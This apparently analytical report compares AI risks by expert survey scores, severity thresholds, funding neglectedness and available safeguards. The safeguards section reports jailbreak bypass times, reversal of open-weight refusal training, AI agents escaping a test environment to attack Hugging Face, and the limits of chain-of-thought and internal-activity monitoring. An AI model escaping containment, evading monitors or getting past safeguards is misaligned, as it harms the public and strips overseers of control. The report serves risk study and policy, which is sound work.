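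The top five compare differently when ranked by chance of catastrophe instead of mean severity. False information is only 0.05 points behind dangerous capabilities on mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe is 40% lower. Competitive dynamics falls from joint first to fourth. Ranking by chance of catastrophe is closer to ranking by expected harm, because the worst outcomes contribute most of the expected harm on a steep scale. But the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, so the data are too imprecise to rank one above the other.

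The experts gave full probability distributions, which are far more detailed than a risk matrix requires. Saeri and colleagues also published their data, so anyone who prefers a steeper scale can recalculate the ranking.

### How far to trust the panel

The panelists were specialists in AI risk, with no particular record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Worried people may also be more willing to take part. Of the 826 experts invited through the two channels the team could track, 163 completed the survey. Each risk had its own group of raters (only 34 people for environmental harm, for example), so a difference between two scores may partly reflect a difference between the two groups.

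The categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes cyberattack, weapons development, persuasion, AI development and self-replication, which is most of what companies track in their safety frameworks, so readers can't tell from its score whether the experts were more afraid of hacking or of persuasion. Weapons and cyberattacks also appear as a separate risk. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%.

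The scores are also suspiciously high. All 24 risks were given at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even after mitigation, so the experts may not all have meant the same thing by "catastrophe". Several mentioned a threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently dividing $100 billion by five years, and one thought AI-assisted scams had already passed it. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole gained. An expert who adds up losses this way will give a much higher probability than one who imagines a single huge disaster. An average of 10% could mean that everyone said 10%, or that one expert in ten thought catastrophe was certain and the rest thought it impossible.

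Forecasting tournaments are little help in checking the panel's percentages. Their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, but one of the main tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people or more. The panel's view of which risks are worst probably deserves more trust than its percentages.

### Where to set the bar for severe harm

Companies also set severity thresholds, and OpenAI has two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Severity is one of five criteria the company uses to decide which capabilities to track most closely. The threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is much lower because the company wrote that document to meet Californian and European legal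 requirements.

| Bar | People harmed | Financial loss | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2026 | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | A single incident |
| Delphi study | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | Five years |

The newer document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, but OpenAI was still using it on 1 September to rate its Astra model's hacking ability (*Path to Astra*).

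The choice of bar can change which risk ranks first. In an invented example, a cyberattack on payment systems has a 35% chance of costing $5 billion, a 4% chance of costing $150 billion and a 1% chance of costing $400 billion. An engineered pathogen has a 1% chance of killing 500 people, a 2% chance of killing 20,000 and a 1% chance of killing 2 million. For simplicity, the cyberattack kills nobody and the pathogen has no economic cost.

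| Chance of passing each bar | Cyberattack | Pathogen | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | 40% | 4% | Cyberattack |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1% | 3% | Pathogen |
| Delphi study | 5% | 1% | Cyberattack |

The order changes twice, even though the risks stay the same, because each bar implies a different exchange rate between lives and money. In the Delphi study, $100 billion counts the same as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The rate is $20 million per death in OpenAI's 2026 framework and very roughly $100 million in its 2025 framework. A low rate makes it easier for an expensive disaster to qualify than a deadly one, which may have helped environmental harm and unemployment score so high with the Delphi panel.

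Scoring by expected harm removes the need for a severity threshold but still requires an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. The cyberattack has an expected cost of $11.75 billion and the pathogen an expected toll of about 20,400 deaths, so the pathogen is worse if a death is valued at more than about $576,000. A threshold for single incidents also excludes any harm spread over thousands of separate cases, however large the total.

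### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the risk of disasters that have rarely or never happened. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts with an event that could lead to an accident and lists the barriers that would have to fail before anyone came to harm. They estimate how likely each barrier is to fail, given the failures before it, and multiply the probabilities along the chain. They then add the probabilities of all the chains that lead to the same kind of accident. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment of this sort, with ranges of values and probability distributions instead of numbered levels.

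Applied to AI, a very simple version might go like this. Each year 20 groups try to use a model to make a pathogen. Of these, 10% get past the model's safeguards, 5% of those produce a working agent, and 20% of those release it before anyone stops them:

20 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.02 releases a year, or one every 50 years

A regulator could compare that figure with an explicit risk threshold, which is the highest acceptable probability of a given size of harm. If the threshold were one release per 1,000 years, the developer would need to make the risk 20 times smaller, a target that can't be read from a red cell in a matrix. The developer could meet it by cutting the share of groups that get past the safeguards from 10% to 0.5%, provided the other numbers stayed the same.

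The calculation is weak because nobody knows the inputs well. If each of the four could be three times too high or too low, the true rate could be anything from one release in about 4,000 years to more than one a year. Barriers can also fail together. A trick that gets a model to answer a dangerous question might also get past the software that monitors it, and the second barrier would then add much less protection than calculated. The analysis also omits any route to disaster that nobody has thought of. Still, critics can see and dispute each number, which is difficult with a colour rating.

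OpenAI's frameworks define severe harm but don't specify what probability of it would be acceptable. They require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk or bring it to "acceptable levels". Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years, or about 2% a year, would be intolerable under many frameworks for other risks.

Some capabilities also suit this method better than others. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. It is in the early stages of developing an approach to harmful manipulation, and it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. Manipulation may have no single moment, comparable to the release of a pathogen, where a chain of events begins or ends. An analyst who ranks all four by expected harm must make a rough guess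 for manipulation, because leaving it out would amount to scoring it zero.

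## Where does extra effort reduce the most risk?

The risk with the highest expected harm is not always the best place to spend the next million dollars, because it may already be well funded or hard to reduce. Many funders therefore compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Open Philanthropy (a large funder now called Coefficient Giving) and 80,000 Hours (a non-profit that gives career advice) did the most to develop this framework.

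### How the framework works

Open Philanthropy judges a problem's importance by how many individuals it affects and how deeply, which for an AI risk is close to expected harm. All else equal, it prefers problems that get less attention from others, especially other major philanthropists. *Philanthropic cause prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes the criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness, for when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone.

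80,000 Hours turned the criteria into ratios. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* gives them as:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Importance is the good done per share of a problem solved, tractability is the share solved per proportional increase in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources per extra dollar. When the three are multiplied, the shared terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. To make tractability easier to judge, 80,000 Hours asks what share of a problem would be solved if the resources spent on it doubled. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests 10% to 100% for an easy problem and perhaps 1% for a hard one.

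In a hypothetical example, risk A is five times as important as risk B but gets ten times as much funding. The two are equally tractable, since increasing either risk's funding by 1% solves 0.1% of that problem.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 5 units | 1 unit |
| Current spending per year | $200 million | $20 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.5% | 5% |
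| Share of the problem this solves | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Good done | 0.25 units | 0.5 units |

The extra $1 million does twice as much good on B, but that doesn't mean B should end up with more money than A. B's advantage disappears once its funding reaches $40 million, and from then on the best split is five dollars for A to every dollar for B.

The equation is true of any problem because the middle terms cancel. An analyst who gives tractability the same value at every level of spending, however, is assuming diminishing returns. Going from $20 million to $40 million then solves as much of a problem as going from $200 million to $400 million, so each dollar in the second case does a tenth as much. Economists call this pattern logarithmic returns. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt considers it a good first approximation for research and similar work.

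One reason to expect logarithmic returns to effort is that nobody knows in advance how hard a problem is. If the solution might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, each doubling of the budget in that range has roughly the same chance of solving the problem. Cotton-Barratt extends this argument to a field containing many separate problems.

But the choice of curve can decide the ranking. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities. Doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar on the logarithmic curve, but lowers it by only 23% on GiveWell's. If A and B both followed GiveWell's curve, A's tenfold funding would cut the value of its next dollar by a factor of about 2.4, too little to offset its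 fivefold importance. The extra $1 million would then do about twice as much good on A, the reverse of the earlier answer. GiveWell works mostly on global health, however, so its curve may not suit AI safety.

### Where growth rate enters

Growth rate affects all three factors. Faster growth in a capability makes serious harm more likely by any given date, which raises importance. It also leaves less time for work to take effect, which makes slow measures, such as training specialists or building a stockpile, less tractable. And because fast growth attracts attention and money, the problem may not stay neglected.

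Fast growth alone is not enough to decide whether a risk deserves more money. Suppose faster growth doubles the chance of serious harm within five years, makes half of the useful projects finish too late, and prompts other funders to triple their spending. An extra dollar would then do 2 × ½ × ⅓ = ⅓ as much good as before, even though the risk is worse. If other funders had not reacted and all the useful projects could still finish in time, the same dollar would do twice as much good as before.

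There is still a general case for favouring risks that might arrive soon. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) bases it on uncertainty about when each risk will arrive, diminishing returns, and the expectation that more people will work on these risks in future. Money spent today on a distant risk is likely to make less difference because others will also spend money on it before it arrives.

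For example, one risk might arrive in two years and receive $50 million a year until then, or $100 million in total. Another might arrive in ten years and receive $20 million a year now, with funding that doubles every two years and totals $1.24 billion by the time the risk arrives. The second risk looks more neglected today, but an extra $1 million would add 1% to total funding for the first risk and only 0.08% for the second. This comparison counts early and late money equally, though early money is worth more if it is spent on training people or building tools that later work will need.

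Funding for cyber defence fits the idea that fast growth in a capability attracts money. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor) listed three areas for the AI resilience programme run by the foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI: children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. By June, *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba) had added cyber-resilience. Neither gives a reason for the change, but Mythos Preview's hacking results came out between the two publications.

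OpenAI itself went much further. It began its cybersecurity grants as a $1 million programme and, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, committed $10 million in credits for its models in February 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion of subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. This makes cyber defence much harder to call neglected, although it is not equivalent to $1 billion in grants because OpenAI sets the price of its own products.

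Some victims can remain neglected even when the risk as a whole is not. Zaremba points out that many large companies can afford to protect themselves, and so expects the foundation to focus on important organisations with fewer resources. Extra money may therefore help a school network far more than a bank.

### Where the money goes

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers from mid-2026, gives approximate totals for the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety:

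| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

These five funders expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, with well over half of the 2026 total coming from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other's programmes. The Longview figure doubles the growth in its total over the first half of the year. Still, an increase this large would make the work less neglected. If returns are logarithmic and the risks and available projects stay the same, an extra dollar in 2026 would do about 30% as much good as one in 2025.

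The bulletin does not divide the money by risk, and funders often don't either. Coefficient Giving's AI fund supports technical safety research, governance and capacity building, according to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. Much of this work could reduce several risks at once. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute is funding a test of a training method that could make a model's behaviour easier to predict, and that funding can't sensibly be assigned to hacking, biology or persuasion alone.

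Biosecurity has the clearest funding figures. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, says its biosecurity team expects to direct more than $100 million during the year. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals*, a listing for researchers, puts the open call at about $10 million. Besides AI risks, the money covers air filters, protective equipment and the threat from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. On AI and biology, the team's priorities are tests credible enough to prompt action and safeguards that resist determined misuse. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes a related project on how well benchmark scores track what AI can do in a real laboratory.

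The grants for testing manipulation are much smaller. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports grants of $500,000 and $200,000 to the research groups FAR.AI and Apart Research, respectively, to develop evaluations for the EU's AI Office. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget is more than 140 times their combined $700,000, but that compares a full year at the biggest funder with six months at a small one. The $700,000 also can't be taken as the world's total spending on the problem.

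In Britain, the largest grants went to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the institute pooled money from governments and companies, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) describes a smaller programme on what happens when health care, energy grids and other systems come to depend on AI. The alignment funding may not continue at the same rate, because *The Alignment Project* (UK AI Security Institute) says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

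Lists of AI safety funders also omit money from other funders. Granted's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026) describes Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year fund from ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, with democracy, education and creative work among its targets. The bulletin's table omits it, so anyone using that table to judge how neglected AI's effects on democracy are would miss a fund worth about $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving itself planned to spend $10–30 million on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

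The data are most limited for AI research automation. Zaremba's list of four areas for the OpenAI Foundation includes neither this risk nor disinformation. But some work on model safety would also make automated research safer, and grant totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Counting papers or staff instead of dollars would avoid the gaps in financial reporting, but someone would still have to assign each paper or person to a risk.

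### Objections to the framework

An analyst can compare problems fairly wherever their boundaries are drawn, as long as the same boundaries are used throughout. Cutting a problem into ten equal parts divides both its importance and its funding by ten, so the value of an extra dollar stays the same. Critics say that boundaries are arbitrary and that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, but mistakes come from mixing boundaries. Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year on cybersecurity, of which $100 million is specifically for AI-enabled attacks. As a share of spending, an extra $1 million is 1,000 times larger when measured against the smaller figure. But if doubling the $100 billion would solve 20% of the problem, and all the money is equally well spent, doubling the $100 million would solve only about 0.02%. An analyst who counts only the AI-specific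 money but guesses that doubling it would solve 10% of the whole problem has overrated the benefit by a factor of 500.

Extra effort can also bring increasing returns. A regulator can't use a half-finished evaluation, and a shared tool can make everyone else's work more valuable. For example, Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, whose data standard makes test results comparable across models and laboratories. Each new result becomes more useful if more evaluators use the standard. Defenders of the framework reply that increasing returns are more common within a single project than across a whole field, where people tend to fund the best opportunities first. A funder can account for increasing returns within a project by comparing complete projects. The defenders' reply is weaker for a field with only a handful of researchers, where one grant might create the team that makes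 later grants worthwhile.

The basic calculation also treats risks separately, although they are connected. If work on risk A in the earlier example also solved the same share of a third risk, as important as A, spending the extra $1 million on A would do as much good as spending it on B. AI research automation is the obvious example because it affects how soon every other capability arrives. An analyst can add these benefits to a risk's importance, but must then avoid counting them again when scoring the other risks.

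*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. People sometimes ignore a problem because they can't do much about it, so low funding may be a sign that extra work would achieve little. The formula can account for this if the analyst lowers the estimate of tractability, but tractability is usually harder to estimate than importance or neglectedness because it means predicting the results of work that nobody has done yet. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* acknowledges that very few people try to solve the equation with actual numbers.

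The possible errors are large. The suggested values for an easy and a hard problem differ by a factor of 10 to 100, while B's advantage over A was only a factor of two, so it would vanish if B were half as tractable. A funder can reasonably treat the criteria as proxies, as Oehlsen does, and use them to draw up a shortlist before studying specific projects. But the criteria can't decide between two AI risks with similar scores.

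Specific projects can provide better evidence. Founders Pledge reports that FAR.AI found Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when users made it directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A small amount of outside testing evidently led to a large improvement on that narrow problem, though more refusals in tests do not necessarily mean less harm in actual use.

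## How much do safeguards differ from one risk to another?

Google could make Gemini refuse more requests to promote violence because it runs the model itself and can recognise the requests it wants to block. With other risks, a developer may lack one or both of these advantages. Much depends on whether harmful requests look different from legitimate ones and whether an attacker also needs something physical. Other factors are who pays for the safeguard, whether anyone can measure its success, and whether it still works once anyone can download the model.

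The available technical safeguards are similar for every risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, groups them by whether they limit what a model knows, train it to behave well, detect and block harmful use, restrict who gets access, or help outsiders defend themselves. Developers usually combine several because each has known weaknesses.

### Biology

Data filtering removes documents on dangerous subjects from the training data so that the model never learns about those subjects. The University of Oxford (2025) reports that a filtered model resisted further training on up to 25,000 papers on topics related to biological threats. By that measure, filtering was more than ten times as effective as earlier methods. Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, because the downloaded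 copies also lack the filtered knowledge.

But the gap may not last. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that its effects might not survive further training. Filtering also has other drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that pathogen data that could help an attacker also helps researchers develop vaccines, and that a model can sometimes infer dangerous information from harmless sources. Developers therefore rely more on safeguards that operate after release.

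One safeguard is the classifier, a program that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Companies have added classifiers and other safeguards against biological misuse. The UK AI Security Institute measured their combined effect by asking experts to defeat the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The first took ten minutes and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that novices would need far longer.

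That is a large improvement, but it comes from comparing only two systems, and the experts eventually succeeded with both. The institute had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. The number of hours is also an imperfect measure of risk, because an answer that gets past the safeguards may still be wrong, or useless to a novice.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) estimated that bypassing safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Protection also varies among companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. Because an attacker can choose the weakest model, one company's excellent safeguards protect the public less than its own test results suggest.

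Biology has a second line of defence because nobody can cause an epidemic with text alone. An attacker has to obtain materials and make the agent, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers and orders. Screening works whichever model the attacker used, including an open-weight one. The physical barriers to nuclear weapons are even higher. OpenAI cites the need for fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, and concentrates its CBRN safeguards on biological and chemical threats.

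The best estimate of what these measures could achieve together comes from a forecasting study, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarises in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

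| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, the precautions remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). Since each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, this would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. However, the model safeguards in this scenario include requiring developers to keep the weights of the most advanced models private. Capable open-weight models already exist, so the 0.4% figure applies to a world with tighter controls than today's.

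The forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. Most expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's answers would put the annual risk at 1.5% given that result, rather than 0.3%.

Later laboratory evidence pointed the other way. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial, run by the research group Active Site, of how access to language models affects practical laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found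 a fivefold improvement from AI. Such trials give biosecurity a better measure of progress than written tests, although they are still far from measuring attacks.

### Cyberattack

A security team looking for flaws in its own software asks a model much the same questions as a criminal looking for flaws in someone else's. Suppose a company receives a million requests about biology and a million about software, and 50 in each group are malicious. If 500 of the biology requests concern dangerous viruses, including all 50 malicious ones, blocking them also blocks 450 legitimate requests. If 200,000 of the software requests involve looking for security flaws, again including all 50 malicious ones, blocking them also blocks 199,950 legitimate requests, many of them from defenders.

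Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI concluded no single safeguard will be enough, because defensive and offensive techniques overlap. The company combines monitoring with access controls.

Vetted access avoids some of the difficulty by checking who the user is as well as what they ask. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models' Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers* describes a programme that would give cyberdefence workers more capable tools than ordinary users get. Anthropic had similar reasons for limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic then released a safer version of Mythos in June and described that release as deliberately conservative. Vetting can fail if a malicious user gains access to an approved account,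 and small organisations may struggle to qualify even though they need the help.

Defenders then have to use their head start to fix software, which makes patching the nearest equivalent to DNA screening. Patching protects users whichever AI model an attacker uses, but it depends on thousands of software makers and millions of users, and AI gives them less time. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Publishing a fix is therefore not enough if the update takes weeks to arrive.

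Defenders' workload is also growing. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained emergency responders. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are finding and repairing flaws, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. The number of disclosed flaws doesn't show whether security is improving, because it rises both when defenders search harder and when software gets worse. Losses from attacks and the time from a fix's release to its installation are more useful measures.

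### How long before open-weight models catch up?

Releasing a model's weights openly removes most of the safeguards a developer can use against hacking. A company can't monitor a model on somebody else's computer, ban its users or recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse requests. Safeguards barely impeded AISI's tests of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests.

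The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long defenders have before a new hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. AISI measures the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

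In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index to reach a similar figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The most recent evidence is from December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became available in November, matched a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI judged that the lag had "broadly held", although the models that anyone can download had become better at hacking.

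Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated lags of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 to be level with a closed model released about six months earlier.

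| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
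| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The differences may partly reflect the tests. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily to popular benchmarks, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. Either would make a general index understate the lag in carrying out long cyberattacks. The cyber estimates are the better guide for planning cyber defences.

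Open-weight models are also cheaper. In AISI's July tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable. An attacker who can afford many more attempts with a cheaper model may not need the best one.

Restricting closed models can still help when open-weight models are several months behind, because that is long enough to repair a lot of important software. The UK AI Security Institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* went too far in June 2026 when it argued that there was little point in debating such restrictions with open models so close behind. If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Restricting Astra would help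 only if defenders used that time to patch software.

### AI research automation and autonomy

A company that automates its own research wants the model to do the work, so training it to refuse would defeat the purpose. Vetting users doesn't help either, because the user is the developer. The remaining options are to monitor the model, limit what it can access, and control how quickly more capable models arrive.

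OpenAI tightened all three in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of the company's AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. A new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and sends suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

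OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it (inference). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates this by describing it as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing AI. If the monitored work uses 100 units of computing power, monitoring adds 20, which is one-sixth of the combined total. If that work is only 30% of everything the company runs, monitoring adds 6% to the whole. The proportion also varies a good deal from one kind of work to another.

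According to eWeek, an OpenAI spokesperson said that customers would not directly pay for the monitoring, so the company bears the cost. It has also lost time to pauses, stopping reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to competitors while the public gets much of the benefit, which gives every company a reason to do too little. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls for international coordination as well as stronger safeguards. Although Pachocki, as OpenAI's chief scientist, has a direct interest in rivals slowing down too, this incentive problem is real.

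Security measures more clearly benefit the company that adopts them. Isolating models from the internet limits the damage they can do, and OpenAI also strengthened the encryption and protection of its weights. A company has a strong commercial reason to prevent theft of its weights. Theft would also undo the company's other safeguards, as an open release would.

It is hard to know whether monitoring works. Evaluators can stage bad behaviour and count how often the monitors catch it, but if the monitors flag nothing during a month of real use, the models may have behaved well or the monitors may have missed something. Errors in measuring a model's capabilities can also leave it unmonitored. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, in Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated its abilities.

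The task may also get harder. Part of the monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent, though it uses two measures that the researchers call imperfect. Large training runs need enormous amounts of computing power, and this something like a physical bottleneck helps a company or government control the pace of research. It is much less useful against a model that has escaped and needs only enough computing power to run.

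### Social influence

A request to write a moving speech might come from a charity or from a disinformation campaign, and the speech could be identical. With sycophancy, there may be no harmful request. A lonely user asks for reassurance, and the harm builds up over weeks of conversation. Blocking individual requests therefore works poorly for most of this category, apart from obvious cases such as the requests to promote violence that FAR.AI tested.

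An alternative is to train models for accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute found that methods which made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so this training might remove some of the most effective techniques. But it would not prevent flattery or messages that mislead by using true facts selectively. The institute also found that small open-source models trained for persuasion could rival larger, more expensive ones. A persuasion campaign may therefore not need a frontier model, so the lag between open and closed models provides little protection against this risk.

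Product design can address harms that arise in ordinary conversation. A company can limit how long an app encourages people to keep talking, make it direct users in distress to human help, or withdraw a bad update, as OpenAI did in 2025 with one that made ChatGPT too flattering. AISI found in April 2026 that the phrasing of users' messages affects how sycophantic models are, which gives designers something specific to work on. Age checks let a company apply stricter settings to children, but adults lose some privacy. A company may have to give up revenue to make its product safer, because longer conversations and more frequent visits can be good for business.

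Provenance marks are labels or hidden signals that record where an image, video or piece of text came from. They can help a newsroom or social network identify AI-generated material, but only if the tool that made it adds the mark and the newsroom or network checks for it. They don't help when the content's origin isn't the problem, such as when a chatbot encourages the delusion of a user who already knows it is a chatbot.

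OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release rather than test models for it beforehand, which makes sense for influence operations. Because a single political message reveals very little, a company has to recognize a campaign from a pattern, such as a thousand accounts posting variations of the same message, and it can see that pattern only once people are using the model. The approach fails for open-weight models because a company can monitor only its own service.

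That preference is harder to justify for conversations with vulnerable people, because monitoring only after release would detect a harm only once someone had suffered it. OpenAI evidently considers some social harms testable before release, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of how the model responds to users under 18 and tests that use simulated conversations about mental health.

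### Does "hard to safeguard" mean "low priority"?

The table compares the four areas. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above, and the first column of answers applies only to typical requests.

| Risk | Can harmful requests be told from legitimate ones? | Is there a physical bottleneck? | Do safeguards survive open release? | Who pays? | Can success be measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
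| Biology | Often | Yes: materials, equipment and laboratory skill | Filtering may, for a time; DNA screening does | AI developers and DNA suppliers | Partly, through expert attacks on safeguards and laboratory trials |
| Cyberattack | Rarely | No | Model safeguards mostly don't; patching does | AI developers, software makers and users | Partly, through patching times and losses |
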